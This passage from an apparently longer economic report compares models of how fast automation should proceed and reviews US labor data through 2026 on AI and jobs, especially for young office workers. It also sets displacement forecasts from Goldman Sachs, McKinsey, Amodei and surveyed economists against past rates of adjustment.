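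Levy Yeyati calculates a best speed of *κ* = 0.36, at which adoption takes about 12 years to go from 10% to 90%. He contrasts it with a market speed of 0.90, which takes about five years. But the market speed is only illustrative, and the range he takes from surveys of AI adoption, 0.3 to 0.6, includes his best speed. The best speed also depends on his assumption that giving up on work for good is five times as bad as being unemployed.

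Levy Yeyati's historical parallel doesn't help much either. He presents Ford's introduction of the moving assembly line in 1913 and 1914 as displacement outrunning Detroit's labor market, but it is a poor example of workers who can't find jobs because Ford struggled to keep its staff. Output per worker tripled within 18 months, annual turnover reached 370%, and Ford then more than doubled wages, to $5 a day, to keep workers from leaving.

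In the model, better retraining allows faster adoption without more people giving up, and retraining capacity built before the peak helps more than capacity built in response to it. These policy lessons depend less on the details above because they would hold in almost any model where people need time to retrain.

### When a faster transition does less harm on average

Speed can also help displaced workers. *The Labor Market Consequences of Rapid Sectoral Shifts* (Grigsby and Zorzi, 2026) models an economy in which one sector gradually declines while another grows. Workers in the model differ in age and skill and can move to better jobs over time. As the transition speeds up, more workers gain from it, but the worst losses get larger.

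In a model applied to the shift away from fossil fuels, workers lose a substantial amount of lifetime earnings if the shift is completed in 2060. Completing it ten years earlier lowers the average loss but raises the largest losses by a fifth.

A faster transition can reduce the average loss while increasing the largest one. In a hypothetical slow transition, nine workers each lose 4% of their lifetime earnings and a tenth loses 20%, for an average loss of 5.6%. In a faster one, the nine each lose 3% and the tenth loses 24%, for an average of 5.1%. Whether the faster transition is better depends on whether one cares more about the average or about the tenth worker.

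A likely reason for the lower average is that good jobs in the growing sector arrive sooner. A 35-year-old who moves to a growing industry now has 30 years to benefit, but only 20 if he first spends ten years in a shrinking one. A 58-year-old has little to gain from the new jobs and loses the old job that a slower decline would have let him keep until retirement.

This also helps explain why Grigsby and Zorzi reach a different result from Levy Yeyati. In their model, a faster decline in one sector comes with faster growth in another. In Levy Yeyati's basic model, AI displaces workers faster while the supply of tasks for them stays fixed. Grigsby and Zorzi's assumption fits the energy transition well, because a country that closes coal plants sooner has to build their replacements sooner. It is less obvious that automating office work twice as fast would create new work twice as fast. In the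 cotton industry, power looms ruined handloom weavers decades before new tasks became widespread.

Even if the first assumption holds, the average improves because more people gain. That does little to protect the people who lose most, who are the workers that matter most for the incumbent test.

### Slower invention or slower adoption

Fast transitions may hurt some workers badly, but Lehr and Restrepo found no benefit in slowing technical progress itself. In their simulation, average welfare was 0.42% lower when the machines that replaced routine workers improved half as fast but eventually became just as good. Slower progress by Chinese exporters lowered average welfare by 0.05%.

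Yet in the same model, a temporary tax on the machines does help. For example, two firms might each pay a worker $100 a day. One could replace its worker with a machine that costs $95 a day, and the other with a machine that costs $60. Under a $10 daily tax, the first firm keeps its worker, and the economy gives up a saving of only $5. The second firm still replaces its worker, but the government can give the $10 it collects to households. If slower technical progress made the machines cost $10 more instead, the first firm would still keep its worker, but the second firm's extra $10 would go toward the machine itself, leaving no tax revenue to give to households.

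Lehr and Restrepo recommend taxing the machines that automated routine jobs at 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, then lowering the tax toward zero. This would have turned the lifetime welfare loss of workers in those jobs into a gain of up to 1%, and reduced everyone else's gain from 8% to 6% or 7%. They also recommend a tax of 5% to 10% on Chinese imports during the 1990s, though it would have removed only a small part of the losses of workers hit by imports.

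When workers in the model can save, the best policy holds back the new technology almost completely for the first four or five years. This is much like announcing the change well in advance, which gives workers time to save and start looking for other work. Telephone companies gave operators similar but shorter notice, two or three years before a cutover. The tax on the technology must end, however, partly because propping up pay in disrupted jobs weakens the incentive to leave them.

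In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2025) argue that a government should slow automation even if it doesn't care how income is shared, because firms automate faster than is efficient. Displaced workers take a long time to find new work and can't borrow much in the meantime. Automation lowers their income in the early years and raises the economy's income later. Firms weigh the early losses against the later gains using the market interest rate. But a worker who has used up his savings would give up far more future income for a dollar today than that rate implies. Because firms ignore this, they give the early losses too little weight and automate too quickly.

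In the 2022 draft of their study, Beraja and Zorzi recommended using a tax to halve the pace of automation, according to a Dartmouth news release, *Study* (2022). The tax could end after about 40 years, when displaced workers would have moved or retired. Beraja and Zorzi estimated that the benefit would be equivalent to a permanent 4% rise in consumption. In the published article, they say only that the best pace is "considerably lower" than the one firms choose.

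Both pairs of researchers want a temporary tax that slows the adoption of machines. Lehr and Restrepo's negative result is about slowing invention, so it doesn't contradict this. The two pairs support the tax for different reasons. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, firms adopt machines at an efficient pace and the tax helps those who lose out, whereas in Beraja and Zorzi's the pace itself is inefficient. Beraja and Zorzi's argument depends on how short of cash displaced workers are, so generous unemployment insurance or easier credit would weaken it.

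Lehr and Restrepo also leave out congestion in retraining, the central effect in Levy Yeyati's model. They call it an important reason for gradual change and a natural extension of their work. If a rush of displaced workers slows everyone's return to work, slower progress might bring gains that their model leaves out, and their finding that it brings no benefit would be too pessimistic.

All of these taxes are second-best. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a government that could identify the displaced workers and pay them directly would have no reason to tax machines. The United States has tried this for workers displaced by trade, through Trade Adjustment Assistance, with little success. Officials have to certify that imports caused each job loss, which is slow and often a matter of judgment. Payments under the program rose by less than one cent for every dollar of earnings that workers lost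 to trade.

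## AI and American jobs to the end of 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next four years *generative AI*, which produces text, computer code and images on request, spread through American offices. If it causes a fifth large displacement of workers, the labor statistics so far cover only the beginning. Up to the end of 2026, employers laid off unusually few people but also hired few, and the clearest signs of harm are among people in their early twenties who want office jobs.

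### Few layoffs and little hiring

The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000. Yet the unemployment rate was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and the number of unemployed people had fallen from 7.8 million to 6.9 million. Economists quoted in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) attribute this to an aging workforce and slower immigration, which mean that employers can create very few jobs without leaving more people unemployed. Low unemployment is therefore weaker evidence of strong demand for workers than it was when the labor force was growing quickly. Average hourly earnings rose 3.0% over the year while prices rose nearly 4%, so an hour's pay bought about 1% less.

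Layoffs were rare. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. In September employers laid off only 1% of their workers and made new hires equal to 3.4% of their workforce. That hiring rate is low for an economy near full employment. It was about the same in December 2025, when it was already below its pre-pandemic level, according to the NYC Comptroller's *What Is Going on with NYC Jobs?*. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, in which people with jobs are unusually safe but job seekers have fewer openings to apply for.

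### Studies that find little effect

If AI were displacing many workers, the mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast. In October 2025, researchers for the Budget Lab at Yale University compared how much the mix had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how much it had changed in similar periods after computers and the internet arrived. They report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that the mix changed only slightly faster after ChatGPT's release, and that the faster change had begun before the release. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI held steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to have come from such jobs.

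The researchers acknowledged that a test this broad would detect turmoil across the economy but could miss harm to a small group. Their data also end in the summer of 2025 and so leave out a year in which AI improved a great deal.

Figures from 2026 look similar, however. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by three researchers at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, also found that unemployment had not risen more for workers whose tasks people often automate with Anthropic's model, Claude, than for other workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasts this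 finding with an earlier warning of mass unemployment by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The government's household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked has no occupation and doesn't count toward either group in comparisons of this kind. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, these comparisons will miss the people most affected.

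Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided this problem by looking at all recent graduates, whether or not they had ever held a job. They used the same household survey to follow people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were no longer studying. They focused on June, July and August, when a new class of graduates is looking for work and the group's unemployment rate is nearly 2 percentage points higher than in other months. They suspected that the summer of 2026 might be the first in which employers used AI widely enough for an effect to show.

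Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four and checked whether recent graduates had fared worse than older graduates and young people without degrees. For example, if unemployment rose from 7% to 8% among recent graduates and from 2.5% to 3% among older ones, this method would put the effect at half a point. In the data, recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in 2026, and it did not rise significantly compared with either group. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu also counted the "sidelined unemployed", people who want a job but aren't actively looking, which raises the graduates' rate by nearly 2 points.

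That is good evidence against a collapse in the job market for graduates, but a survey can easily miss a moderate effect. If it covered 1,000 recent graduates each summer and 7% were unemployed, chance alone could move the rate by 2 percentage points from one summer to the next. A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst and now serves coffee also counts as employed, and the study leaves out those who went back to school because they couldn't find work.

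### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records, which cover far more people than surveys do, show a change. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and divided them into fifths.

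Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Workers over 30 in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

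The 19% is a gap between two groups, so it overstates how many jobs young people lost overall. This table applies the changes to 100 young workers, 57 of whom started in the more exposed occupations, as in the ADP data:

| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57 | 51 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 43 | 47 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Growth in the less exposed occupations made up for about two thirds of the loss, but young workers still fell behind. Every older age group in the sample grew, by as much as 11%.

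Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early patterns, not proof that AI caused them. They used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but not in the second, where employment of workers over 40 rose. This is the strongest sign that AI was the cause, since higher interest rates or a slump in technology companies would not obviously produce that pattern. The gap also persists when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

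Three results weaken the case. First, young workers' employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, but only 9 points less when the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Perhaps something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates' prospects. But AI may also be best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

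The exposed occupations had also begun to lose ground before ChatGPT. Compared with the least exposed occupations, they gained about 13 points between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, because office workers could work from home during the pandemic while workers such as waiters could not. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022. The other 17 came later, so a return to normal can't explain them. But AI could do little office work in 2022 and 2023, and SIEPR's review cites research that found hiring in exposed occupations slowed after interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' earlier tests with added controls found no notable decline among beginners until 2024. AI therefore explains the later part of the decline better than the beginning.

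The most serious doubt is whether the pattern holds for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was similar in both sources, at more than 20 points. The sources differ mainly in education, health care and government, where exposed young workers did better than others in the Census survey. AI is probably reducing hiring of young people in business offices, but some of them may be finding office work in hospitals, schools and public agencies.

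### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

A larger estimate of AI's possible effect counts jobs that employers never created. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would imply, according to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report summarized in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, published the report with RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. RAISE US's partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

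The researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend line for white-collar employment to 2026, which gives 33.4 million jobs. The actual number was about 31.9 million, leaving a gap of about 1.5 million. Some 700,000 of that gap is a fall in white-collar employment since April 2023, a period in which the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 is growth beyond the April 2023 level that the trend line projected but that never happened.

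The estimated shortfall depends heavily on the trend line used. Earlier in 2026, *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Burning Glass's chief economist, Gad Levanon, put it twice as high, as the title suggests. Starting the trend at a different point could easily produce such a difference. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) gives average growth of 49,000 white-collar jobs a month in the decade to April 2023. If that growth had continued for another three and a half years, there would be about 2.8 million more white-collar jobs than there are now. But that decade was mostly a long expansion and ended with a hiring boom, while the years from 2005 to 2019 include the deep recession of 2008.

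Interest rates could explain some of the shortfall. When borrowing is expensive, people take out fewer mortgages, companies buy each other less often and investors put less money into new firms, so banks, law firms and software companies need fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposure to interest rates explained almost none of the gap among young workers. But they based their measure on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected manufacturing and construction, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

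Over-hiring during the pandemic could also have slowed later hiring. A firm that normally adds two people a year but added ten across 2021 and 2022, instead of four, could add nobody for the next three years and end up where it would have been anyway. This can explain much of the fall since 2023, but it explains less of the shortfall, because a firm that corrects its over-hiring returns to its usual path and doesn't drop below it. Levanon adds that white-collar employment had only just caught up with its pre-pandemic trend by late 2022, so there was little excess to correct. Measured against a flatter trend, like the one behind the 1.5 million, the excess may have been larger.

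Levanon points out in *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core* that white-collar industries kept increasing output after 2022 while their employment flattened or fell. Weak demand doesn't explain this pattern well, and higher interest rates alone would normally have held back output as well as employment. Firms were getting more from each worker, and AI may be one reason. Another is that firms with spare workers from the pandemic could grow for a while without adding more.

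Job postings give the estimate some support. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed across the broader economy. The drop is small. If the average share had been 20%, for example, it would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

### What the same tests would have found earlier

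The Yale researchers compared AI with the early years of computers and the internet. This is a reasonable way to judge whether AI is changing the job market faster than usual, but it can't show that AI is harmless. An economist who ran the same test in 1984 would probably have found nothing alarming. Routine jobs' share of American employment fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year after 1979, which would have added up to 1.6 points after four years, in the middle of the deep recessions of the early 1980s. Routine workers' pay loss reached 16% after 22 years, but if it grew steadily, it would have been only about 3% after four, small enough for most surveys to miss.

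National data would also have failed to show the effect of the surge in Chinese imports, which had eliminated less than 1% of American jobs by 2004. Comparing furniture towns with other towns could have revealed the damage sooner, because so much of it was in a few places. But the country had just been through the 2001 recession, and economists would have argued about whether the recession or the imports were to blame, as they now argue about interest rates and AI. Telephone operators are an even clearer example of local job losses that national data didn't show. Their number nationwide was still rising in the 1920s while operators in one town after another lost their jobs.

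So studies of narrow groups deserve more weight at this stage than the national averages. The earlier episodes first appeared as a sharp change for some group or place while the totals looked normal, and the ADP records show a similar change. But with enough age groups, occupations and regions to look at, someone will find a group that is doing badly in any year, and most such slumps don't grow into anything larger.

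The national figures rule out a combination of rapid displacement by AI and slow re-employment. If AI had been displacing workers fast enough to eliminate a tenth of all jobs within five years, and people needed two years on average to find new work, unemployment would have risen by more than 3 points by the fourth year. A rise that large would be obvious and concentrated among workers in exposed jobs, but their unemployment has risen no more than other workers'.

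AI may also have had less than four years to affect jobs. In a Census Bureau survey cited by SIEPR's researchers, only about 20% of American firms report using AI. About 5% of firms report any effect on their number of employees, and increases are as common as decreases. If firms only began to use AI seriously in 2025 or 2026, the right comparison is with the first year or two of the earlier episodes, when there was hardly any visible effect on jobs.

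### Who pays when employers stop hiring

Slow hiring also accounted for much of the decline in routine jobs and in factory jobs exposed to Chinese imports. In the ADP data, too, the whole employment gap for young workers in AI-exposed occupations came from slower hiring, and these workers were no more likely than others to leave their jobs.

The 11% fall involves almost none of the people who held those jobs at the start. A programmer who was 24 in November 2022 was 27 or 28 by June 2026 and had moved into an older age group. Those aged 22 to 25 in 2026 were mostly still students when ChatGPT appeared. So far, AI has done little measurable harm to workers who already held these jobs, and much of the adjustment has fallen on people entering the workforce. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California that college-educated workers in exposed jobs are being laid off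 more often.

This displacement will do relatively little harm if the young people who can't get these jobs find comparable work elsewhere, but the evidence that they do is incomplete. Growth in less exposed occupations has offset most of the jobs missing from exposed ones, but no one has yet shown what the new jobs pay or whether the same people took them. Employment figures don't show whether the work is comparable, just as they didn't for the young women who missed out on switchboard jobs, because typing and waiting tables count equally as employment. According to SIEPR, unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Fairlie and Wu's finding doesn't contradict this, because they looked for a jump in the summer of 2026 and the rise was gradual.

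If these people are only starting late, the gap should close as they reach their late twenties, but it will move up the age groups if employers keep preferring experience that they never had a chance to gain. Among workers aged 26 to 30, the gap is currently between 5 and 7 points, less than half its size among younger workers, and in one of the two samples it is too small to distinguish from zero.

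Weak hiring hurts older workers as well as young ones. Employers still lay off well over a million people a month for ordinary reasons, and those people now have to look for work when few firms are hiring. American insurers, for example, had cut jobs for 13 months in a row by November 2026. A 50-year-old claims adjuster whose office closes may not have lost her job to AI, but if other insurers are using AI instead of filling vacancies, she will find it harder to get another one. Drafters had the same trouble when their firms closed after the rest of the trade had moved to computers. Workers who keep their jobs also have less chance of promotion or better pay, because there are fewer offers elsewhere.

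### Whether a recession would bring the losses forward

In their outlook for 2027, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs predict one more year of low hiring and few layoffs "before AI displacement begins to have a larger impact in subsequent years". They base this on the past loss of routine jobs, which American employers eliminated mostly in recessions. Firms tend to keep unneeded staff while business is good and cut them when sales fall. Goldman's economists estimate that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers.

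On this view, a recession would turn slow hiring into layoffs, and much of the harm would shift from young people to workers who already have jobs. Those laid off would all be searching at once, while few employers were hiring. Displaced workers did worst under these conditions in the earlier episodes.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that firms are keeping people they no longer need. They regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually, like earlier ones. Lichtenberg reports that Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich in which the filling is shrinking while the bread grows. AI does more of the central task, but someone has to tell it what to do, check the result and take responsibility for it. McCrory similarly says there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task. If they are right, there is no backlog of unnecessary jobs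 for firms to cut in a recession.

The political writer Richard Hanania is also skeptical of an AI jobs crisis, but his reasoning supports Goldman's case. He argues that managers keep employees for reasons unrelated to output, such as having people to boss around, having someone to share the blame, and not wanting to feel guilty about dismissing them. That may well explain why layoffs are so rare. But if he is right, firms employ people whose work AI could already do. A recession weakens most of those reasons for keeping them, partly because managers can blame the economy for layoffs they would otherwise feel guilty about.

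Growth in output per worker gives some reason to think that any backlog of job cuts is smaller than Goldman fears. White-collar firms have been producing more without adding staff, so they have already made some of the savings by not replacing people who leave, which leaves fewer jobs to cut later. But firms can cut jobs this way only as fast as people quit or retire, and fewer people quit when few employers are hiring.

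Goldman's prediction is hard to test for now, because another quiet year would fit both its view and Narayanan's. Goldman's economists expect the American economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027 with no recession, and other forecasters expect unemployment between about 4.1% and 4.5%.

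## Forecasts of AI automation set against the speed of past adjustment

Goldman Sachs' economists expect AI to displace up to 9% of American workers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that it could push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The first figure includes everyone who loses a job over the whole transition, even those who soon find another, while the second includes only people who are out of work and looking for a job at a given time. Other forecasts estimate how many people will change occupation or how many hours of work machines will take over.

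Suppose AI takes over a fifth of the working hours at a company with 100 employees, which is the work of 20 people. Lower prices bring in new customers, so the company cuts only eight jobs. Three of the eight workers were about to retire, and four of the other five find new jobs by the end of the year. A journalist could accurately report that AI had automated 20% of the work, eliminated 8% of the jobs, displaced 5% of the workers, or left 1% unemployed.

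### Goldman Sachs and McKinsey

Goldman's estimate comes from an October 2026 note by its economist Joseph Briggs, who assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15% and displace workers at the same rate as earlier technologies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). According to a Chinese news article on the note, each 1% that technology added to productivity pushed 0.5% to 0.6% of workers out of their jobs and lowered hiring by about 0.2% of employment (赵, *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*). At those rates, a 15% rise would displace up to 9% of workers and lower employment by another 3% through slower hiring.

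In Goldman Sachs' podcast *How will AI impact the labor market*, Briggs expects AI to displace 15 million workers over ten years, or 1.5 million a year, and predicts that unemployment will rise by less than one percentage point in any year. American employers create about 30 million jobs a year and eliminate about 29 million, so a 5% increase in job creation would supply the extra 1.5 million. That is a fair argument about the number of jobs, but it doesn't show that displaced workers would get them. In the towns exposed to Chinese imports, the new jobs went mostly to other people.

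The mild forecast for unemployment also depends on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs. In Goldman Sachs' *How will AI affect the US labor market*, Briggs used an earlier estimate that AI would displace 6% to 7% of workers, and expected unemployment to rise by 0.6 percentage points if this happened over a decade. About 0.65% of workers would lose their jobs each year, so the forecast implies that they would be out of work for about 11 months on average. If they took two years to find work, unemployment would rise by more than a point.

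Goldman's earlier estimate ranged from 3% to 14% of workers, which shows the uncertainty better than the single figure of 9%.

*Workforce in motion*, from the consulting firm McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans, or 7% of employees, will have to change occupation by 2035, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. It projects that automation will reduce the demand for labor by the equivalent of 36 million jobs, and that economic growth and new industries will add more than 40 million. Most of that change would happen inside occupations, as when a bookkeeper spends less time on data entry and more on advising clients.

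In this forecast, the new jobs pay better than the old ones but are hard to move into. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two fifths of jobs, while about 60% of the growing employment is in the best-paid two fifths. Only about one in seven of the workers who have to move could do so with little or no retraining. Almost half would face large gaps in skills, lower pay or a long wait for a required credential. Among 11 million people, those shares are about 1.6 million and 5 million. Although the total looks manageable, the same mismatch in skills kept older men out of computer-intensive work after 1980.

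Daron Acemoglu, also speaking on Goldman's podcast, expects net job losses of less than 2% to 4% within five years. He thinks most companies, except in software engineering, lack reliable, easy-to-use applications built on AI models. His figure is lower than Goldman's, but each percentage point is a worse outcome because it counts only losses that new jobs don't offset.

### Amodei's warning

Amodei forecast unemployment of 10% to 20% within one to five years. He also said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The yearly rate of displacement implied by the unemployment forecast depends on how long people stay out of work. If unemployment starts at 4% and displaced workers take two years on average to find a job, employers would have to displace about 3.3% of all workers a year for unemployment to reach 10% within five years, and about 8.7% a year for it to reach 20%.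 If finding a job takes five years on average, the rates fall to 1.9% and 5.1%.

Unemployment has fallen since he made the forecast, so the change would now have to be faster. With about three and a half years left, the same calculation gives between 2.4% and 9.7% a year.

By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. Lichtenberg reports that he invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that total use of something may rise when it becomes cheaper to produce. If AI automates 90% of a job, Amodei argued, "everyone does the 10% of the job". But according to IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a Chinese news report, he wrote in a policy essay that June that large and lasting job losses were quite likely even if governments tried to soften them. He proposed wage insurance and tax breaks for firms that keep their staff, and a basic income if demand for labor falls permanently.

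His company, Anthropic, has also published milder possibilities. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three levels of disruption that the company outlined in September 2026. In the headline case, one in five white-collar jobs is lost within four years, or 5.4% of those jobs a year. The loss as a share of all workers depends on which jobs count as white-collar. Under the narrow definition behind the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs, they make up about a fifth of employment, and the loss is 1% of all workers a year. If they make up half, the loss is 2.5% a year.

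### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They gave an overall forecast, then separate forecasts for scenarios in which AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid.

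In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average.

The main measure is the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The table gives the economists' median forecasts.

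| | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Unemployment, 2030 | Unemployment, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 61.5% | 59.2% | 5% | 5% |
| Overall forecast | 61.0% | 58.3% | 5% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 59.3% | 55.0% | 6% | 6% |

Much of the decline comes from an aging population, which would lower participation even without AI. Karger and colleagues treat the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios as AI's effect. By 2050, that gap is 4.2 percentage points, or roughly 10 million people.

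The economists expect AI to affect labor force participation far more than unemployment. A government that watched only the unemployment rate would miss most of the harm they forecast. The same is true in Levy Yeyati's model, where nearly all of the damage comes from people who stop looking for work.

In the forecast, just over half of AI's effect on participation, 2.2 points, arrives by the beginning of 2030, and the rest takes another twenty years. Over about four years, that is a fall of 0.55 points a year, or 0.9% of the workforce leaving annually. Karger and colleagues stress that the resulting levels have precedents, since participation was below 60% in the 1960s, before most women had paid jobs. But the speed is much less familiar. The employment rate of American men aged 25 to 54 fell by about 0.16 points a year between 2000 and 2019, and people regarded that as a serious problem.

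Superforecasters gave a similar figure for rapid progress, 54.6% participation in 2050. AI specialists expected 8% unemployment that year, compared with the economists' 6%. These figures are medians, and the uncertainty around them is wide. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives the economists' 80% range for participation in 2050 under rapid progress as 45.5% to 61%. The top of that range is close to today's level, while the bottom would mean tens of millions of people out of the workforce.

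Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Those who completed it may have had unusually strong views or an unusual amount of time. Weighting the economists by region and experience only partly corrects for this.

### Which forecasts fall within past experience

The next table puts the forecasts on a common scale. The yearly rates are shares of all workers, but they still count different things.

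| Forecast | What it counts | Share and horizon | Main assumption | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Workers displaced | Up to 9% in 10 years | A 15% productivity gain displaces workers as past gains did | Up to 0.9% |
| Ramírez and colleagues | Workers changing occupation | 4% to 10% by 2035 | New demand exceeds the work that machines take over | 0.4% to 1.0% |
| Acemoglu | Net jobs lost | Less than 2% to 4% in 5 years | Reliable business applications arrive slowly | Less than 0.4% to 0.8% |
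| Anthropic's headline scenario | White-collar jobs lost | 20% of them in 4 years | One of three levels of disruption | 1.0% to 2.5% |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid progress | People who leave the labor force because of AI | 2.2% of adults by 2030 | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 0.9% |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployed people | 10% to 20% within 5 years | New jobs do not make up for lost ones | 1.9% to 8.7% displaced |

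The earlier estimates of retirement and reallocation suggested that an occupation can lose about 4% to 5% of its jobs a year before displaced workers start to accumulate. For a national forecast, the limit depends on the share of all workers employed in the affected occupations. If that share is 30%, the limit is 1.2% to 1.5% of the whole workforce a year, and if it is 20%, the limit is 0.8% to 1.0%.

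McKinsey's forecast falls within past experience, except perhaps at the top of its range, while Goldman's is near the limit of past experience. If the displacement is spread across many occupations, retirement and ordinary job changes can absorb most of it, but if it falls entirely on occupations employing a fifth of workers, those occupations lose 4.5% of their jobs a year. Goldman's rate is also about twice the 0.4 points a year by which routine jobs shrank after 1979. Part of that difference comes from how the two are measured, since more people leave an occupation than it loses in jobs. Briggs compares the shock to that of the late 1990s and early 2000s, which is not reassuring by the incumbent test.

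Acemoglu's figure is also within the range of past rates, though a net loss of jobs that outlasted a recession would be new. Anthropic's headline scenario, at 5.4% of white-collar jobs a year, is slightly above the limit.

The economists' forecast for rapid progress is well above the limit. Their 0.9% counts only people who give up on work altogether. In Levy Yeyati's fast transition, about two in five displaced workers did so. If the same share did so here, employers would be displacing about 2.2% of all workers a year. Even the low end of Amodei's forecast exceeds the limit, and the high end is more than five times the limit.

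Some single occupations have already shrunk faster than the limit. Briggs studied 25 that technology hit especially hard, including file clerks, typists, travel agents and bank tellers. On average, they lost about 25% of their jobs in five years, or 5.6% a year. Photo processors lost nearly 60%, or about 17% a year, as people switched to digital cameras. Firms can therefore cut an occupation quickly, but these 25 were among the worst hit, and most were small. A photo processor who lost his job in 2005 was competing with a few thousand others in an economy that was otherwise hiring. If office work as a whole shrank at that rate, tens of millions of people would be looking for work at the same time.

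A recession could also push the job losses in a moderate forecast over the limit. In the 25 occupations, each additional point of national unemployment cut employment by another 4% over the five years. A four-point rise, as in a severe recession, would increase a five-year loss of 25% to 41%, or 10% a year.

### Capability and adoption

Nearly all of these forecasts combine a prediction of what AI will be able to do with a prediction of how quickly employers will use it. AI's abilities have advanced faster than most people expected. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of the tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a person, had doubled about every seven months for six years. OpenAI's GDPval test uses work tasks that take professionals seven hours on average. According to Tawil, expert judges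 rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as at least equal to a professional's 83% of the time on a sample of 220 of these tasks.

Forecasters have sometimes greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a test of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best score to be about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it was about 50%. Long-range forecasts have also moved closer. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a large survey of AI researchers put the arrival of high-level machine intelligence at 2047, 13 years sooner than the previous survey had a year earlier. The economists' 14% chance of rapid progress may also be too low.

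Predictions of job losses, by contrast, have been too high. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey of businesses expected AI to reduce their headcount, but a year later only 14% reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Even so, 39% now expect cuts in the coming year. They may be overestimating again, or the cuts expected earlier may just be taking longer than predicted.

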